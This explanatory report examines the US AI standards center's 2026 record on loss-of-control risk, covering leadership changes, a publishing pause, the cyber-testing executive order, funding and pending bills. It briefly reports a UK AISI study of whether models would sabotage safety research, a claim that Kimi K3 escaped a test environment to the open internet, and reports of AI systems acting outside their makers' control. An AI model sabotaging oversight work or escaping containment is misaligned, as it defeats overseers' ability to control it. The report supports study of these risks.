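UK AISI does much of the same cyber work. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. UK AISI also worked with the center on Kimi K3.

But UK AISI also publishes propensity evaluations. In a 2026 alignment case study, it tested whether leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and it found no confirmed cases of sabotage. Its Frontier AI Trends Report also covers loss of control. The center's list of updates has nothing comparable to the sabotage study.

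The contrast shows that a government institute can do and publish this research, but it does not establish that the June 2025 announcement is why the center has not done so. UK AISI has a much larger budget, and the American institute had not published such evaluations before the announcement either.

### Tests of American models that remain private

The center does test American models, and the GLM-5.2 report includes some of the results. To compare capabilities, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off. The companies do not offer these versions to the public, so the center must have had special access. It could use such access to study what models do without instructions, but the report gives only capability scores for these versions.

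The center may have run propensity evaluations on American models that its public reports don't cover. Some results may appear in system cards, the documents companies publish about new models, which sometimes describe outside testing. A halt on publishing in June 2026 may also have kept some of the center's work private.

The government has also kept its rules for judging new models largely secret. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the government has a confidential framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the records and sued for them, and the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus still called the framework only "very partly" revealed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model's tendency to act without instructions affects those decisions.

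## Who directs the center and what it may publish

The center's weak position in the government may explain its thin public record on loss of control better than the sentence on "demonstrable risks" does. In 2026, it lost two directors, and White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on AI models. But these events began ten months after the June 2025 announcement, so they can explain the thin record only from then on.

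### A four-day director and new testing agreements

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director. The White House removed him four days later, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Earlier that year, the administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". That dispute had nothing to do with what the center should test, so Burns's removal is weak evidence about whether the center turned away from loss-of-control risks.

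That spring, Commerce Secretary Lutnick also invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center, Reuters reported in October, citing The Information. This may matter more than the other change. Kratsios had criticized the old institute's "x-risk evals" in July 2025, so if he accepted, a skeptic of such tests has helped manage the center since about April.

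Chris Fall replaced Burns. In early May, the center announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Fall said the "expanded industry collaborations" would help the center scale up its work "at a critical moment", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the agreements without explanation, Transformer reported. NIST's list of the center's updates still includes agreements with the nonprofit OpenMined and the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, but none with the three companies.

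Taking down a web page does not cancel an agreement, and two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer in July that the center was still testing frontier models.

### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump gave other agencies the lead on one kind of model testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is the text of his executive order. In it, he told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to do two things within 60 days:

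- Develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA's director would use it to decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask whether its model was covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

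Trump also stated that this part of the order did not authorize any mandatory license or clearance for new models.

The three agencies had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but Trump's order did not name the center. It also did not mention autonomy, deception or AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. The dangers it describes are foreign adversaries and criminals who use AI to break into computers. In June 2025, the department had given three examples of risks to test for. The order covers only the first, cybersecurity, but it did not take away any of the center's own tasks.

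A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources. Those sources expected the center to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials believed the order had assigned a new group to do work the center was already doing.

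The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials might reasonably want to withhold details of what such a model can do. Gizmodo's summary does not suggest that anyone wanted to suppress findings about loss of control.

### What the center stopped publishing

The center kept publishing after the June instruction. It released its report on GLM-5.2 in July, joint work with UK AISI on Kimi K3 the same month, a report on GLM-5.3 in September and guidance on control incidents in October. The Associated Press (AP) report of 8 November, carried by ABC News, that the center "has stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad. Two weeks after that story, the center published another draft, on measuring uplift.

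On 28 October, the center's partner Scale AI also released DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Further down, the AP describes the halt more narrowly, as applying to reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. This is closer to what the Journal and Transformer reported, but it doesn't explain the center's reports on Chinese models. The last model report before the pause was on a Chinese system, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The next, on another Chinese system, GLM-5.2, came out less than six weeks after the Journal's story. Either officials never meant the pause to cover Chinese models, or they soon made an exception for them.

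The reports may have covered less after they resumed. In August, Representative Ro Khanna cited reporting that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in its evaluations of Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 report fits this description, since it has no section on censorship, which the center covered in its 2025 report on DeepSeek. In the AI Action Plan, the White House had told the center to publish such findings "as appropriate".

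Since June 2026, the center has published reports on Chinese models, general guidance and some comparison scores for American models, but no separate report on an American model. It published none in the year before the pause either, so the pause cannot explain why the center published no propensity evaluation of an American model in its first year under the new name. The pause may have kept the center from publishing tests it has run since. But officials probably would not have let the center publish the October guidance on control incidents if they had wanted to keep it off the subject of loss of control altogether.

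### What Budd and Khanna asked for

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote about the halt on 26 June, earlier than the AP's August date for Congress's questions about it. He addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, with a copy to Lutnick (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked the two men to let the center continue its work alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

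Budd supported a large role for the NSA and wanted the agency to work with the center. He argued that published findings help outside researchers and American companies, and he praised the center for exposing security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. He did not mention loss of control.

Fall resigned in July, about three months after his appointment. No one gave a reason, according to *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the center's acting director.

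On 13 August, Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about the missing director and the missing findings on propaganda. He asked four questions, according to the letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), and wanted answers by 1 September:

1. What were the specific justifications for ousting Burns and Fall, for removing documents on the center's agreements with companies, and for blocking its model reports?
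2. How would the department respond to the security problems found in Kimi K3 and prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models?
3. How would it measure and reduce the risks of advanced Chinese open-weight models while the center had no permanent director?
4. Would the center test future Chinese models for disinformation, propaganda and censorship?

Khanna wrote early in the letter that Fall "resigned" but referred to Fall as "ousted" in the first question. No official account of the departure supports the claim that Fall was ousted.

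The question about Kimi K3 comes close to being about loss of control. Khanna wrote that the model had escaped a testing environment and reached the open internet, and he quoted a researcher who said it pursues a goal "by any means necessary". But he treated this as a security problem with Chinese models. Neither he nor Budd asked the center to test what American models do without instructions.

### The voluntary testing framework

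In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reports an official's statement that the White House finished the framework for developers by its August deadline. Stanciuc describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments, done before a model's wider release, that measure what it can do in an attack. Companies can decline to take part.

As described, the framework covers only hacking ability. The results would not show whether a model would attack without being asked, the question the summer's incidents had raised weeks earlier. Trump set the scope in June, before the public learned of those incidents. The government has released only part of its evaluation rules, and the unreleased part may include tests that officials have not described.

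In September, Trump responded to reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control by asking leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The AP reported that, by 8 November, his administration had not said how it would check whether they complied. This is some of the better evidence that the government as a whole has left companies to handle loss-of-control risks, but it is weaker evidence about the center itself, given the October guidance.

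### Under the White House

Trump's order of 29 September on the term "super intelligence", described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), led to the center's new name. The order applies to every department, so the name may not signal a return to loss-of-control risks, although writing on that subject often discusses "superintelligence" in its ordinary sense of a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI" in early December.

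A change in who supervises the center could matter more. On 12 October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. That month, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate AI policy across the government.

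Two former officials told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the AP's story of 8 November did not name. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center but said that Trump had asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

Critics worry that the White House could alter the center's findings or play them down to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy. Others argue that working closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

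The June pause supports the critics, since White House officials had already decided what the center could publish. But the center had little influence while it worked from the Commerce Department, so its supporters have a reason to want it closer to the president. Being closer could give it more influence but less independence. The effect on loss of control would depend on the officials in charge, who keep changing. Cairncross left in November, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting cyber director (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

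### Money, staff and influence

In July, Transformer put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million. The AP's November figure was $10 million a year. Transformer's figure is higher because it includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

This difference also explains most of the gap between their comparisons with Britain. The AP's ratio of about one-eighth implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times the center's funding, which implies just under $90 million. UK AISI also had more than three times as many staff.

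The center is small, but it has the expertise to study loss of control. Transformer reported that the center's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, or making models pursue the goals their developers intend. His role there suggests that the center has not dropped the subject, but it does not show which tests the center runs.

Its results seem to have had little effect on policy. In 2026, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer found that the center was only peripherally involved in these decisions. Its staff appear to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities. But the decision resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary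 Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI czar David Sacks.

Companies have also published little about the center's work. Transformer noted that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the center. The center may have reported problems that the companies did not publish. Still, these documents make it less likely that system cards have disclosed much of its work on American models.

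A lack of money and influence would hold back all of the center's work, including its tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It helps explain why the center publishes less than UK AISI, but not why its published model tests focus so heavily on cyberattacks and so little on uninstructed behavior. The administration's priorities and the ease of reusing existing tests explain this focus better.

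### The bills in Congress

Transformer reported in July that no law sets out the center's current responsibilities, so an administration can change them as it likes. Two proposals in Congress would set out its responsibilities in law.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most a House spending limit allowed. It would also require a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more powers. The House Science Committee considered amendments to the bill in the last week of June.

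The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million for the center and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The center would license and oversee private organizations that audit AI models. Developers of the most advanced models would have to hire a licensed auditor, but they could ignore its recommendations. As of July, the sponsors had not introduced the draft. It had little chance in this Congress because most Democrats thought it would override too many state AI laws, so the sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

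Transformer's account of the two proposals covers the center's funding, powers and place in government, but doesn't mention loss of control or autonomy as risks the center would have to measure. Transformer describes the AI Security and Innovation Act as letting the center do what it already does with more stability, which suggests that the bill would mainly protect existing work. That could make it harder for a White House to shut the center down or take away its tasks. But officials could still leave out autonomy or uninstructed behavior unless Congress listed them among the risks to test for, as President Biden did with "system autonomy" in 2024.

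Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
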